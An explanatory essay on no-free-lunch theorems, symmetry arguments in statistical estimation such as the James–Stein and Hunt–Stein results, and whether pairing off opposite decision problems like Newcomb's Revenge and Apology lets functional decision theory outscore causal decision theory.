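Averaged over all three problems, every search order takes two steps. Igel and Toussaint (2004) give the general formula in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*. If w of n points hold what the searcher wants, any method needs (n + 1)/(w + 1) steps on average. Here n = 3 and w = 1, so the average is 4/2 = 2.

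The tie covers only methods that never open the same box twice. A forgetful searcher who picks one of the three boxes at random each time needs three steps on average. More generally, Marshall and Hinton (2009) prove in *Beyond No Free Lunch* that a randomly chosen method without repeats can be expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen one with repeats, whatever the problems and their weights.

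Two methods can have the same average even if one wins more often. The order 1-2-3 is one step faster than 3-1-2 when the prize is in box 1 or box 2, and two steps slower when it is in box 3. It wins twice as often, but its one loss is as large as its two wins combined. Wolpert's statement that the perverse way of choosing a prediction method wins "as often as the reverse" is therefore true only if one weights each win by its size, as he also says. He speculates that imbalances of this kind might eventually give a reason to prefer the sensible procedure.

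When all methods have the same average score over a class of problems, none dominates another. If one method did at least as well as another on every problem and better on at least one, its average would be better too. So if two methods' scores differ on any problem in the class, each must do better than the other on at least one problem.

Now suppose the prize is never in box 3, which leaves only 100 and 010. The orders no longer all tie, since 1-2-3 beats 3-1-2 on both problems because 3-1-2 wastes its first step on box 3. But 1-2-3 isn't best on both, as 2-1-3 finds a prize in box 2 one step sooner. No order can be best on both, because it would have to open box 1 first for 100 and box 2 first for 010.

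To choose between 1-2-3 and 2-1-3, the searcher needs a view about which of the first two boxes is more likely to hold the prize. If the prize is in box 1 with probability p and otherwise in box 2, then 1-2-3 takes 2 − p steps on average and 2-1-3 takes 1 + p. The order 1-2-3 is faster on average if p is above one half, but it is still slower whenever the prize is in box 2.

### When exactly do all methods tie?

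Schumacher, Vose and Whitley answered this question in 2001. A class of problems is *closed under permutation* if shuffling the values of any problem among its points produces a problem that is also in the class. The class {100, 010, 001} is closed, because shuffling can only move the prize between boxes and the class includes all three positions. The class {100, 010} isn't, because moving the prize to box 3 gives 001, which is missing. Igel and Toussaint's version of the sharpened theorem is that, when all problems in a class count equally, all methods tie on every possible score if and only if the class is closed under permutation.

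Whitley (2004) concludes in *New Insights about No Free Lunch* that if method S beats method T on a set of test problems, then T beats S on the problems that must be added to make the set closed. In the table, 1-2-3 takes one fewer step than 3-1-2 on each of 100 and 010, but two more on 001.

Marshall and Hinton point out that a class that isn't closed guarantees only that at least one score separates at least one pair of methods. This is not enough to show which methods are good. For example, {100, 010} isn't closed, but the orders 1-2-3 and 2-1-3 tie on every score over it, because exchanging boxes 1 and 2 turns the class into itself. Igel and Toussaint say that breaking the symmetry does not lead to a free lunch but makes a "free appetizer" possible.

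Closed classes are rare. Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, count them by grouping together problems that have the same values in a different order. With three points and two values, there are four groups:

- 000
- 100, 010 and 001
- 110, 101 and 011
- 111

Shuffling can turn a problem into any other problem in its group, but not into one from another group. A closed class must therefore include all or none of each group. So 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 nonempty classes are closed, or about 6%. With eight points instead of three, the share falls to about 10⁻⁷⁴.

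These figures don't settle the matter, because people don't draw their classes of problems at random. Igel and Toussaint therefore add an argument about the problems people face. In most practical searches, some points are neighbors, and the values of neighbors don't differ too wildly. A class of landscapes in which the highest point is never next to the lowest can't be closed, because some shuffle would put them side by side. This seems right for landscapes, but some natural classes are closed. Examples include a prize hidden in one of many identical boxes and a combination lock, where a wrong guess rules out only that combination.

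Igel and Toussaint prove that all methods tie exactly if and only if problems in the same group have the same weight. Different groups can have different weights. For example, 100, 010 and 001 could each have a weight of 30%, and 111 a weight of 10%. Weights picked at random would satisfy this condition with probability zero, but small departures from it may produce only small differences between methods.

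### What a false description changes

A searcher starts without knowing which problem she faces, whereas a decision theory starts from a description of the problem. Rowe, Vose and Wright complain in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* that people confuse the symmetries behind the theorem with how those symmetries are applied. Decision problems can have the same symmetries, but whether these produce a tie depends on whether the problem descriptions are true.

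Suppose an agent chooses between two acts, A and B, one of which pays $10 and the other nothing. Swapping the payoffs gives the reversed problem. If the descriptions are true, the swap also changes the description, so the agent can tell which problem she faces. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend the act described as paying $10, which gets her $10 in both problems, and all three dominate this small class.

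If descriptions can be false, two problems can have the same description but swapped payoffs. The comments under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a post that defends FDT, include a case in which an agent reads that A pays $10 and B pays nothing when the opposite is true. The post calls the theory that succeeds here "Bad Decision Theory", which always picks the opposite of what CDT picks. Over all four combinations of description and truth, what this theory gains when the description is false exactly offsets what it loses when the description is true.

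| Act that pays $10 according to the description | Act that really pays $10 | Take the better-looking act | Take the worse-looking act | Always take A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| A | B | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| B | B | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| B | A | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Average | | $5 | $5 | $5 |

The reasoning works for any number of acts. A theory's recommendation depends only on the description of the problem, so it is the same in every problem that shares the description. If each act gets each payoff equally often across those problems, all acts have the same average payoff, and every recommendation does equally well on average. With three acts and payoffs of $10, $4 and $1, every theory averages $5, and so does picking at random.

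Predictors complicate the argument, because the payoff no longer depends on the act alone. Suppose that half of the problems described as Newcomb's problem are genuine. In the other half, a one-boxer gets what a two-boxer would normally get, and vice versa. A follower of EDT averages $990,000 in the genuine problems and $11,000 in the others, while a follower of CDT averages $11,000 in the genuine problems and $990,000 in the others. Both average $500,500 overall, so EDT no longer does better than CDT.

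But not everyone ties in this example. Suppose that, as in Nozick's version, the predictor always recognizes people who decide by tossing a coin and leaves box B empty for them. In the genuine problems they get nothing half of the time and $1,000 the other half, so they average $500. They still average $500 when the payoffs of the two acts are exchanged. For them to tie with everyone else, the class would also need problems with the same description in which the predictor rewards people for tossing coins. Exchanging the payoffs is therefore enough for CDT and EDT to tie, but a tie between all theories requires a larger class of problems.

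*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* reaches a similar conclusion with other examples, including a variant called Newcomb's Revenge. It argues that no decision theory does best across a class of problems that allows unlimited deception, and that the usual remedy for no-free-lunch theorems applies, which is to give some problems more weight than others.

In the $10 example, a small difference in weight is enough to break the tie. Let t be the share of the weight on true descriptions. The sensible rule, which takes the better-looking act, averages t × $10, and taking the worse-looking act averages (1 − t) × $10. The sensible rule therefore does better whenever t is above one half.

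Almost everyone would put t above one half, since most descriptions people rely on are roughly true. But experience supports this weighting only if one already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Suppose an agent has read ten descriptions, all true. If every possible sequence of true and false descriptions counts equally, half of the sequences that fit her experience continue with a false one. The count is the same as for the wet and dry points. It is a version of the philosopher David Hume's problem of induction, to which Wolpert traces the no-free-lunch theorems.

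### Equal averages and losing problems

People also use the phrase "no free lunch" for the diagonal argument. One commenter on the post about the $9 rock says its result is just a no-free-lunch theorem, because for any computable procedure one can construct an environment that predicts it and does it as much damage as possible. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* accepts the name but says the result is different from the theorem about search.

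The tie argument needs a class of problems in which the reversed counterparts carry the same weight as the originals, but nobody in those problems has to know anything about the agent's theory. The diagonal argument needs only one problem for each theory, such as Skalse's DP(XDT), and somebody who can work out what the theory recommends. Changing the weights can break a tie, but it doesn't change whether a theory loses on its diagonal problem.

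Excluding false descriptions doesn't rule out diagonal problems, since everything the agent is told in DP(XDT) is true. A class of problems with only true descriptions may allow one theory to do better on average than another, but it can still contain a diagonal problem for every theory.

A loss of this kind may also have little effect on the average. If XDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and its rival YDT two-boxes, XDT gets $979,000 more than YDT there and $1,000 less on DP(XDT). If these were the only two problems and they counted equally, XDT would lead by $489,000 on average, even though it doesn't dominate YDT.

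## How did statistics use symmetry to find a best rule?

Statisticians also want rules that work well in situations they can't identify in advance. In 1939 Abraham Wald introduced statistical decision theory, a framework for comparing such rules. Suppose a surveyor wants to know the height of a hill. An *estimator* is a rule that turns her readings into an answer. The *loss* measures how bad a wrong answer is. It is usually the square of the error, so an answer that is 3 meters off has a loss of 9. The *risk* of an estimator is its average loss over many sets of readings of the same hill.

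The risk depends on the true height, which the surveyor doesn't know. So each possible height is like a separate decision problem, and an estimator's risk is like V(T, P), except that lower is better. Statisticians call an undominated estimator *admissible* and a dominated one *inadmissible*.

### The estimator that always gives the same answer

Suppose the surveyor takes one reading, X, and its error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If she reports X, her risk is 1 whatever the hill's true height. She could instead ignore the reading and always answer "100 meters". The risk of that answer is zero if the hill is exactly 100 meters high, but 400 if it is 120 meters high.

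No estimator can be best for every height, because it would have to match "always answer 100" on a 100-meter hill and "always answer 101" on a 101-meter hill. To have zero risk on the first hill, it must answer 100 there with probability 1. But normal errors can produce any reading on any hill, so it must also answer 100 with probability 1 on the second hill, where that answer is wrong. *Estimation and convexity* (2003), lecture notes from MIT, uses this argument to show that the constant estimator is admissible, even though it gets no better with more data. Like the $9 rock in the bargaining game, the constant estimator does very well in one situation because it never responds to anything.

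Mackey, Lemionet and Wang (2015), in *STATS 300A*, notes for a Stanford course, draw the same lesson from a coin with an unknown chance of heads. They make the search for a best estimator solvable either by restricting which estimators are considered or by reducing each estimator's many risks to a single number, such as the average or the worst case.

A restriction meant to exclude bad estimators can easily exclude good ones too. Many statisticians have required estimators to be *unbiased*, which means right on average. This excludes the constant estimator, but *Estimation and convexity* has a case in which it also excludes every sensible estimator. Suppose a shop records its number of customers only on days when it has at least one. The daily number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. From one day's record, a statistician wants to estimate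 the chance of a day with no customers. The only unbiased estimator gives 100% if the recorded number is odd and minus 100% if it is even.

### If the data shift, the answer must shift

Symmetry gives a better restriction. Suppose one surveyor measures the hill's height from sea level and another measures it from a quay two meters higher. The second surveyor's readings are two meters lower, so her answer should be two meters lower as well. An estimator is *equivariant* if shifting all the data by some amount always shifts the answer by the same amount. Requiring equivariance excludes the rule "always answer 100", because 100 meters above the quay is 102 meters above sea level. *Theory of Point Estimation* (Lehmann and Casella, 1998), a standard textbook, devotes a chapter to equivariance.

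With a single reading X, the only estimators left have the form X + c, where c is the estimate for a reading of 0. A reading of X is a reading of 0 shifted by X, so the estimate must also shift by X. The error of the estimate is the error in X plus c. Errors in X average 0 and have a variance of 1, so the average squared error is 1 + c².

| Estimator | Equivariant? | Risk at 100 m | Risk at 101 m | Risk at 120 m |
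|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + 2 | Yes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always 100 | No | 0 | 1 | 400 |

The risk is lowest when c is 0, so X is the best equivariant estimator for every true height. This works because the risk of each equivariant estimator doesn't depend on the true height. Comparing two of them therefore means comparing two numbers, whereas most pairs of estimators have risk curves that cross.

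With several readings, the best equivariant estimator depends on how the errors are distributed. *STATS 300A* (Mackey, Miao and Lu, 2015), a later lecture from the same course, shows that the best estimator is the average of the readings if the errors are normal. If all errors within some limit are equally likely, it is the midpoint between the lowest and highest readings.

X does at least as well as every permitted rival on every problem, but only because the symmetry requirement excludes the other rivals. The fairness proposals for decision theories instead exclude problems and allow every theory. One could also apply the statisticians' approach to decision theories, for instance by requiring that a theory recommend the same act after somebody renames the acts. That would exclude the rule that picks the alphabetically first act. But CDT, EDT and FDT would all pass, and so would a rival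 that takes the opaque box in DP(XDT) because it is opaque, so this requirement would not single out a best theory.

### A better estimator from outside

Now suppose the surveyor takes one reading of each of ten hills. She records how far each hill is above or below its height on an old map, and her loss is the sum of the ten squared errors. Reporting her readings unchanged has a risk of 10 and is still the best equivariant estimator. Equivariance now means that if each reading shifts by some amount, its estimate shifts by the same amount.

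Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that this estimator is admissible for one or two quantities but inadmissible for three or more. He had been convinced that it must be admissible, and he thanks two colleagues for helping to break down that conviction. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), then gave a simple formula for a better one. With p quantities, add up the squares of the readings to get S, and multiply every reading by

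1 − (p − 2)/S

If the squares of the ten readings add up to 20, the factor is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. The estimate for a hill that measured 2 meters higher than the map shows is then 1.2 meters higher.

The risk of this estimator is p − (p − 2)² × E[1/(p − 2 + 2K)], where E is the average and K is a Poisson random count with mean equal to half the sum of the squared true differences from the map. If the map is exactly right, K is always 0 and the risk is 10 − 64/8 = 2. The table gives the risk when the map is wrong by the same amount for all ten hills.

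| True difference at each hill | Risk of the raw readings | Risk of the James–Stein estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 10 | 2.00 |
| 1 m | 10 | 6.21 |
| 2 m | 10 | 8.62 |
| 5 m | 10 | 9.75 |
| 10 m | 10 | 9.94 |

The James–Stein estimator has a lower risk for every possible set of true heights, although the advantage almost disappears if the map is badly wrong. It works because random errors tend to make the readings as a group too far from the map, even though each reading is as likely to be too high as too low. On average, the squares of the readings add up to 10 more than the squares of the true differences. S indicates roughly how far to pull the readings back.

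The old map doesn't have to be accurate. The surveyor could pull her readings towards a different map, or towards numbers she made up, and still beat the raw readings for every set of true heights. But each map would give different estimates, and the data give her no reason to choose one map over another. According to Stein, any admissible estimator for three or more quantities involves an arbitrary choice. The raw readings are the best estimator that treats all starting points alike, but they are inadmissible.

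The James–Stein estimator doesn't beat every other rule either. If the map is right, always trusting the map has a risk of 0, while the James–Stein estimator has a risk of 2. James and Stein also note that their estimator is inadmissible. When S is less than 8, the factor is negative, so a hill that measured higher than its height on the map gets an estimate lower than that height. Using a factor of 0 in those cases does better.

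Some people feared that the result depended on squared error, which puts no limit on how much a single mistake can count. James and Stein proved a similar result for losses that level off as errors grow. But it matters that the loss adds up the errors. Stein considers a case that amounts to a map that is right about 99 hills and wrong by 10 meters about one. Pulling the readings towards the map cuts the total risk from 100 to about 50. About 25 of the remaining 50 comes from the one hill, where the raw reading would have a risk of 1. Anyone who cared mainly about that hill should prefer the raw reading. Stein adds that if the loss is the largest single error, pulling the readings towards the map may gain little or nothing.

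### When is it safe to require symmetry?

Some symmetries cannot cause this trouble. Suppose we require only that reversing the sign of every reading reverses the sign of every estimate. If any estimator dominates a symmetric one, so does its mirror image, which reverses the signs of the readings, applies the estimator, and then reverses the signs of the answers. Averaging the answers of these two estimators gives a new estimator that is symmetric. It also dominates the original, because the squared error of an average of two guesses is never more than the average of their squared errors. So if no symmetric estimator dominates a given symmetric estimator, no other estimator does either.

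Stein proved the same for rotations about a fixed point by averaging over all of them. The argument fails for shifts because they can be arbitrarily large in either direction, so no probability distribution gives them all equal weight.

Averaging can also fail for decision theories, even when there are only two acts to rename. Averaging two recommendations means tossing a coin to choose between them, and a predictor may punish people who do that, as the one in Nozick's presentation of Newcomb's problem does.

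### The Hunt–Stein theorem

For shifts and some other symmetries, there is a weaker guarantee that dropping the symmetry requirement cannot improve the worst case. Gilbert Hunt and Charles Stein met while forecasting the weather for the US Army in 1945 and 1946. *Charles Stein and Invariance* (Eaton and George, 2021) reports that they set out to prove that the best symmetric test of a hypothesis always has the best worst-case performance of any test. They found that this holds only for some kinds of symmetry. They lost their manuscript and never published it, but Stein had told Erich Lehmann about the results, and Lehmann spread them. Others later extended the theorem from tests to estimators and other decision rules.

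A guessing game shows why. Towns lie one mile apart along an endless straight road running east and west, and one of them contains a treasure. You start in one of the two towns next to it, chosen by a coin toss. You know these rules but not where the treasure is, and you may search one town. A symmetric rule must give the same directions in every town, such as "go one mile west", which succeeds half of the time.

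No rule has a better worst case. Suppose the treasure is in one of 1,001 consecutive towns, so you could start in any of 1,003. For each starting town, your rule gives one town to search. If the treasure is there, you had a 50% chance of starting where you did, so each starting town adds at most 50% to the sum of your chances of success over the 1,001 possible locations. That sum is therefore at most 1,003 × 50%, and the average is at most 50.1%. The worst case can't be better than the average, and a longer stretch of road brings this limit as close to 50% as we like.

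But another rule can still dominate "go one mile west". One such rule is to pick any town as the capital and go one mile towards it, or west if you are already there. This rule succeeds at least half of the time wherever the treasure is, and every time if the treasure is in the capital. The James–Stein result is similar. The raw readings have a risk of 10 everywhere, while the risk of the James–Stein estimator approaches 10 as the map gets worse. Both have the same worst case, and the theorem implies that no estimator has a better one.

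In a different road network, four roads, labeled north, south, east and west, leave each town and keep branching forever, so the only way back to a town is the way you came. You start in one of the treasure town's four neighbors, each with a 25% chance. "Go one mile west" now succeeds 25% of the time. "Go one mile towards the capital" succeeds at least 75% of the time, because at least three of any town's four neighbors are farther from the capital than it is. The symmetric rule therefore does far worse wherever the treasure is, including in the worst case.

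The counting argument fails here because most of the towns in any circle around the capital are at the circle's edge. If the treasure is within a given distance of the capital, there are about three times as many possible starting towns as possible treasure towns, so the limit on the average is about 75%. Mathematicians call the symmetries of this network the free group on two generators, and Eaton and George trace the first statistical counterexample, from 1950, to the same group. Abrams, Ganzell and colleagues (2025) give another counterexample on an infinite tree. They judge an estimator by its worst-case chance of coming within a set distance of the truth, and prove that some symmetric estimator always does best by this measure on compact spaces, such as a circle.

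The theorem requires a way to spread probability over the symmetries so evenly that applying one more symmetry barely changes the distribution. For shifts, one can give equal weight to all shifts between −n and n. Moving everything by 1 then changes any probability by at most 1/(2n), which approaches zero as n grows. Groups of symmetries with this property are called *amenable*. *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022) lists among them all finite groups, all compact groups, and all groups in which the order of two operations never matters, such as shifts. Changes of scale also qualify, alone or combined with shifts. Statisticians still use the theorem as a shortcut. For example, *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) extends it to a criterion that allows for errors in the statistical model, so the search for the rule with the best worst case can be limited to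 equivariant rules.

The group of all invertible linear transformations in two or more dimensions is not amenable, and Stein found a practical problem in which requiring symmetry under this group excludes a better estimator. The problem is to estimate how much several quantities vary and how they vary together. The usual estimator is the best of those that respect every way of rescaling the quantities and adding multiples of them to one another. Stein required less symmetry. With two quantities, his estimator has to respect adding multiples of the first to the second, but not of the second to the first. These symmetries form an amenable group, and the best estimator that respects them has a lower risk than the usual one whatever the truth is. For two quantities with two observations of each, James and Stein's formulas give a risk of 2.25 instead of 2.54.

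Requiring too much symmetry had excluded the better estimator. But that estimator depends on which quantity the statistician lists first, which is also arbitrary. Stein points out that applying it in both orders and averaging the results improves it again.

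## Can opposite problems be cancelled so that one theory comes out ahead?

Statisticians use symmetry to narrow down the rules they compare, but one can also apply it to the problems. If every problem rigged against a theory has an opposite that favors the theory just as much, the two might cancel, and the remaining problems would determine which theory does better on average. A defense of FDT posted on LessWrong in the summer of 2026 uses this argument.

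It answers the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* on June 29, 2026. He mainly argues that FDT makes no definite recommendations, because it asks what would follow if a mathematical function had an output it can't have. He also denies that FDT earns its followers the most. He imagines a predictor who offers you a single box. She has put $1 million in it if she expects you to two-box in Newcomb's problem, and nothing if she expects you to one-box, so two-boxers end up richer. He answers the charge that this is unfair by pointing out that Newcomb's problem also makes the money in a box depend on your judgment about a decision problem.

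*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* appeared within about a week. It leaves the first complaint to specialists and answers the second.

### Four assumptions

The post starts from a class of problems that meet four assumptions:

1. The agent gets to make decisions.
2. Predictors can simulate her perfectly.
3. She knows everything about the situation in advance, including what kinds of simulation she might be in.
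4. A predictor can only simulate what she does, and has no information about which decision theory she follows.

The third assumption allows her to be unsure where she is. If a real agent and a simulated one see the same thing, neither can tell which she is, but both have the right probabilities. Newcomb's problem meets all four assumptions. A problem in which a predictor pays people according to the theory they follow violates the fourth.

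The third excludes Newcomb's Revenge, a problem Schwarz had used against FDT in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022). The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, and the transparent one holds $1,000, but the demon has tried to detect what the agent would do *in Newcomb's problem*. The opaque box is empty if she would one-box there and holds $1 million if she would two-box. Her choice in Revenge doesn't affect what the demon found, so followers of every theory take both boxes. A follower of FDT gets $1,000, because she would one-box in Newcomb's problem, and a follower of CDT, who would two-box there, gets $1,001,000.

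Suppose the demon finds out by simulating the agent in Newcomb's problem, and the simulated agent knows about the demon's plan. A follower of FDT then has to settle both the simulated agent's choice and the real agent's choice.

| Simulated agent in Newcomb's problem | Real agent in Revenge | Real agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | One-boxes | $0 |
| One-boxes | Two-boxes | $1,000 |
| Two-boxes | One-boxes | $1,000,000 |
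| Two-boxes | Two-boxes | $1,001,000 |

The last row is the best, so FDT recommends two-boxing in both places, and its followers earn as much as followers of CDT. FDT's followers earn less only if the simulated agent believes she is in an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

But if the demon can deceive the simulated agent, so can someone with the opposite aim. In Newcomb's Apology, a predictor simulates the agent in Newcomb's problem and puts $1 million in the opaque box if the simulation one-boxes. Everyone again takes both boxes, but now the FDT agent gets $1,001,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,000.

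### Adding up the scores

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* then gives each problem a weight and adds up the scores. Its list contains Newcomb's problem, Revenge, Apology and two problems in which a predictor pays $1 million to followers of one named theory. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is now perfect, so one-boxers get $1,000,000 instead of an average of $990,000, and two-boxers get $1,000 instead of an average of $11,000.

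| Problem | V for FDT | V for CDT | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor pays followers of CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Predictor pays followers of FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Average with equal weights | $600,400 | $400,600 | $199,800 |

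Revenge and Apology are opposites, and so are the last two problems. The post argues that opposites should have equal weights. Each pair then adds nothing to the difference between the theories, and FDT leads by $999,000 times the weight of Newcomb's problem. If that weight is one fifth, the lead is $199,800.

The same reasoning works for any two theories T and S. Suppose we can pair off the problems in a class so that each problem P has an opposite P′ with the same weight, and each theory gets on P′ the payoff the other gets on P, so V(T, P′) = V(S, P) and V(S, P′) = V(T, P). Then the class adds nothing to the difference between the weighted total payoffs of T and S.

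To prove this, let D be the sum of w(P) × [V(T, P) − V(S, P)] over the class, where w(P) is the weight of P. Replacing each problem by its opposite only reorders the sum, so D stays the same. But the replacement also reverses the sign of every term, so D = −D and D must be zero.

If the class is infinite, the proof also needs the total to be the same whatever order we add the terms in. This requires the sum of w(P) × |V(T, P) − V(S, P)| to be finite, which is guaranteed if the weights add up to 1 and all payoffs lie within fixed limits. Without those limits, the proof can fail. Suppose each problem in the nth pair has a weight of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ and a gap of $2ⁿ⁺¹ between the theories. The weights add up to 1, but each problem adds $1 to one theory's lead. The total keeps returning to zero if we add the problems pair by pair, but it grows without limit if we add two problems that FDT wins for every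 one that CDT wins.

The pairing also has to suit the two theories we are comparing. The list above treats FDT and CDT alike, but puts EDT at a disadvantage. A follower of EDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and wins the million, so she scores the same as a follower of FDT in the first three rows, but neither of the last two predictors pays her. Her average is $400,400, slightly below CDT's. A sixth problem that pays followers of EDT would bring her level with FDT. Separating EDT from FDT takes another case, and the post uses Parfit's hitchhiker problem, in which the driver leaves followers of both CDT and EDT in the desert.

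Small differences in weight can also change the result if the strange problems carry most of the total weight. Suppose Newcomb's problem has a weight of 1%, Revenge 50% and Apology 49%. FDT gains $9,990 from Newcomb's problem but loses $10,000 because Revenge slightly outweighs Apology, so CDT leads by $10.

Even with equal weights, FDT leads only on average. Its followers still earn $1 million less than CDT's followers in Revenge. Restoring FDT's dominance would require removing Revenge from the class of problems, which cancelling doesn't do.

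Deleting every problem that violates the four assumptions wouldn't be enough either. Skalse's problem DP(FDT) would remain, because everything the agent reads about the boxes is true and whoever fills them doesn't need to know which theory the agent follows. A stricter reading of the fourth assumption would allow a predictor to simulate only the agent in front of her. That would exclude DP(FDT), but it would also exclude a predictor who forecasts what a third person will do, as bidders at an auction try to do.

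### Does Newcomb's problem have an opposite?

FDT wins this comparison because every problem on the list has an opposite except Newcomb's problem. The obvious candidate for its opposite is a version in which the predictor announces that she fills box B only for people who will two-box. Taking both boxes then pays $1,001,000, and taking only box B pays nothing. Followers of FDT, CDT and EDT all take both, so this version doesn't separate the theories and can't cancel Newcomb's problem. One commenter under the post counts it in FDT's favor that its followers stop one-boxing once it is obviously a bad idea. Exchanging the payoffs of two *acts* cancels a problem only if the agent doesn't find out about the exchange. If she does, we need a problem that exchanges the payoffs of the two *theories*.

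A diagonal problem can cancel FDT's lead in Newcomb's problem. In DP(FDT), the opaque box is empty if FDT permits taking it and otherwise contains $2,000. Suppose we raise that prize to $1 million. A follower of FDT still takes the transparent box and gets $1,000, while a follower of CDT takes the opaque box and gets $1 million. These are the payoffs from Newcomb's problem with the theories exchanged, so the two problems cancel if they have equal weights. This requires no deception and no check on which theory the agent follows.

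A defender of FDT could reply that DP(FDT) already has an opposite, DP(CDT), so Newcomb's problem would again be left without one. Whether this reply works depends on what CDT permits in DP(CDT).

| What CDT permits | A follower of CDT gets | A follower of FDT gets | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
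| Either box | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 or $0 |

Only the first row offsets the $999,000 that FDT loses in its own diagonal problem, DP(FDT). But CDT can hardly recommend the transparent box alone. Its followers would know that the opaque box held $1 million and that nothing they did now could empty it, so by CDT's reasoning they should take it. If CDT recommends the opaque box, that box is empty, and by the same reasoning they should take the transparent one. It isn't clear what CDT recommends here, if anything. With Skalse's original prize of $2,000, FDT would lead by $1,000 in both the first and second rows, which is exactly what it would lose in DP(FDT). So whether the two diagonal problems cancel can depend on the size of the prize.

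Fallenstein's evil problems give a cleaner example. In the one built around modal UDT, modal UDT goes left and gets $1,000, while an agent that always goes right gets $2,000. We can build another around the agent that always goes right. That agent then gets $1,000, while modal UDT gets $2,000 because it can easily prove that going left pays that much. The two problems are exact opposites, so if we weight them equally, a sophisticated theory earns the same on average as a rule that ignores the problem entirely. This supports the argument's underlying idea that we learn little about a theory from a loss if anyone could arrange the same loss for its rival.

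There is also no agreement about which problems are opposites. Schwarz sees Newcomb's problem and Revenge as completely analogous, because one favors people disposed to one-box and the other favors people disposed to two-box. If these were the only two problems and they had equal weights, FDT would gain $999,000 in the first and lose $1,000,000 in the second, so CDT would come out slightly ahead. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* pairs Revenge with Apology instead. The pairing doesn't affect the sum once the weights are set, but it is the only reason anyone has given for the weights. FDT leads if Newcomb's problem, Revenge and Apology all count equally, but CDT leads if Apology has no weight because nobody ever apologizes this way.

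A rule that turns any problem into its opposite could make the choice of opposites less arbitrary. There are two natural candidates.

The first rule swaps the names "FDT" and "CDT" wherever they appear in a problem. This pairs the two predictors who pay according to the theory's name, and it pairs DP(FDT) with DP(CDT). But Revenge and Apology don't mention any theory, so the rule leaves both unchanged and gives no reason to weight them equally.

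The second rule swaps "one-box" and "two-box" in the condition for filling the opaque box. This turns Revenge into Apology, and it turns Newcomb's problem into the honest reversal, where all three theories tie. On a list of these four problems, with equal weights within each pair, FDT leads by $999,000 times the weight of Newcomb's problem. This is probably the best version of the argument, because it applies the same rule to Newcomb's problem as to the others and FDT still wins. But it needs both rules, since the second doesn't address predictors who pay by name. Neither rule deals with the version of DP(FDT) that has a $1 million prize, unless CDT recommends the transparent box in DP(CDT).

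### What does the simulated agent know?

The first objection in the comments under the post is to the third assumption. A commenter accepts that the real agent should have all the information, but sees no reason why the simulated one should. A simulated agent who knew she was simulated would be a poor guide to what the real agent will do. The reply is that she knows only that she *might* be simulated, and that the real agent is equally unsure whether she is simulated herself.

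That works in Newcomb's problem, where the real and simulated agents see the same thing. As the commenter points out, it doesn't work in Revenge. If the simulated agent knows that the real agent faces Revenge, but sees Newcomb's problem herself, she can infer that she is simulated. When she two-boxes, the demon doesn't learn what she would do in an ordinary Newcomb's problem, which is what he wanted to know. So a fully informed version of Revenge is arguably a different problem from the one Schwarz described.

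Schwarz's version doesn't need a simulation either. Suppose an agent really faced Newcomb's problem yesterday and took one box. Today somebody offers her two more boxes and has put $1 million in the opaque one only for people who took both yesterday. Nobody has told her anything false, but she didn't know yesterday that her choice would matter again today. The third assumption excludes this case too, because it requires her to know everything in advance. That makes it much stronger than a ban on deception, and few people ever satisfy it.

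Another reply in the comments uses two problems with different stakes to show what goes wrong without it. Mini Newcomb has $1 in the transparent box and $1,000 in the opaque one. Bloody Revenge has $1 million and $1 billion, and the contents of its opaque box depend on what the agent does in Mini Newcomb. Suppose she cares equally about both problems. One-boxing in Mini Newcomb gains her $999 there but costs her $1 billion in Bloody Revenge, so FDT now recommends two-boxing. FDT therefore has no single answer to Mini Newcomb by itself. One has to decide which problems to include, give them weights and tell the agent.

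If a follower of FDT does know the weights, the case for FDT changes. On the list above, being disposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem is worth

$999,000 × w(Newcomb) + $1,000,000 × [w(Apology) − w(Revenge)]

more than being disposed to two-box. With equal weights for Revenge and Apology, this is positive and she one-boxes. With weights of 1% for Newcomb's problem, 50% for Revenge and 49% for Apology, it is −$10 and she two-boxes. She then earns the same as a follower of CDT on these three problems instead of falling $10 behind. So she leads or ties whatever the weights are, and the argument no longer needs symmetry, only an agent whose probabilities are correct.

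Some defenders of these theories put their claim this way. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, reports that Abram Demski told him FDT is supposed to maximize expected utility according to the agent's *prior*, her probabilities before she learns which situation she is in. MacAskill objects that a person whose prior favored avocado sandwiches, but who has since discovered she prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. A comment under his critique answers that the best policy according to her prior was always to eat whichever sandwich she turned out to like. This seems right, but it doesn't help somebody whose prior is wrong about how common Revenge is. The commenter who raised the first objection makes a similar point about AI systems, which may well meet predictors who can simulate them but have no good reason to assume that their own priors are accurate.

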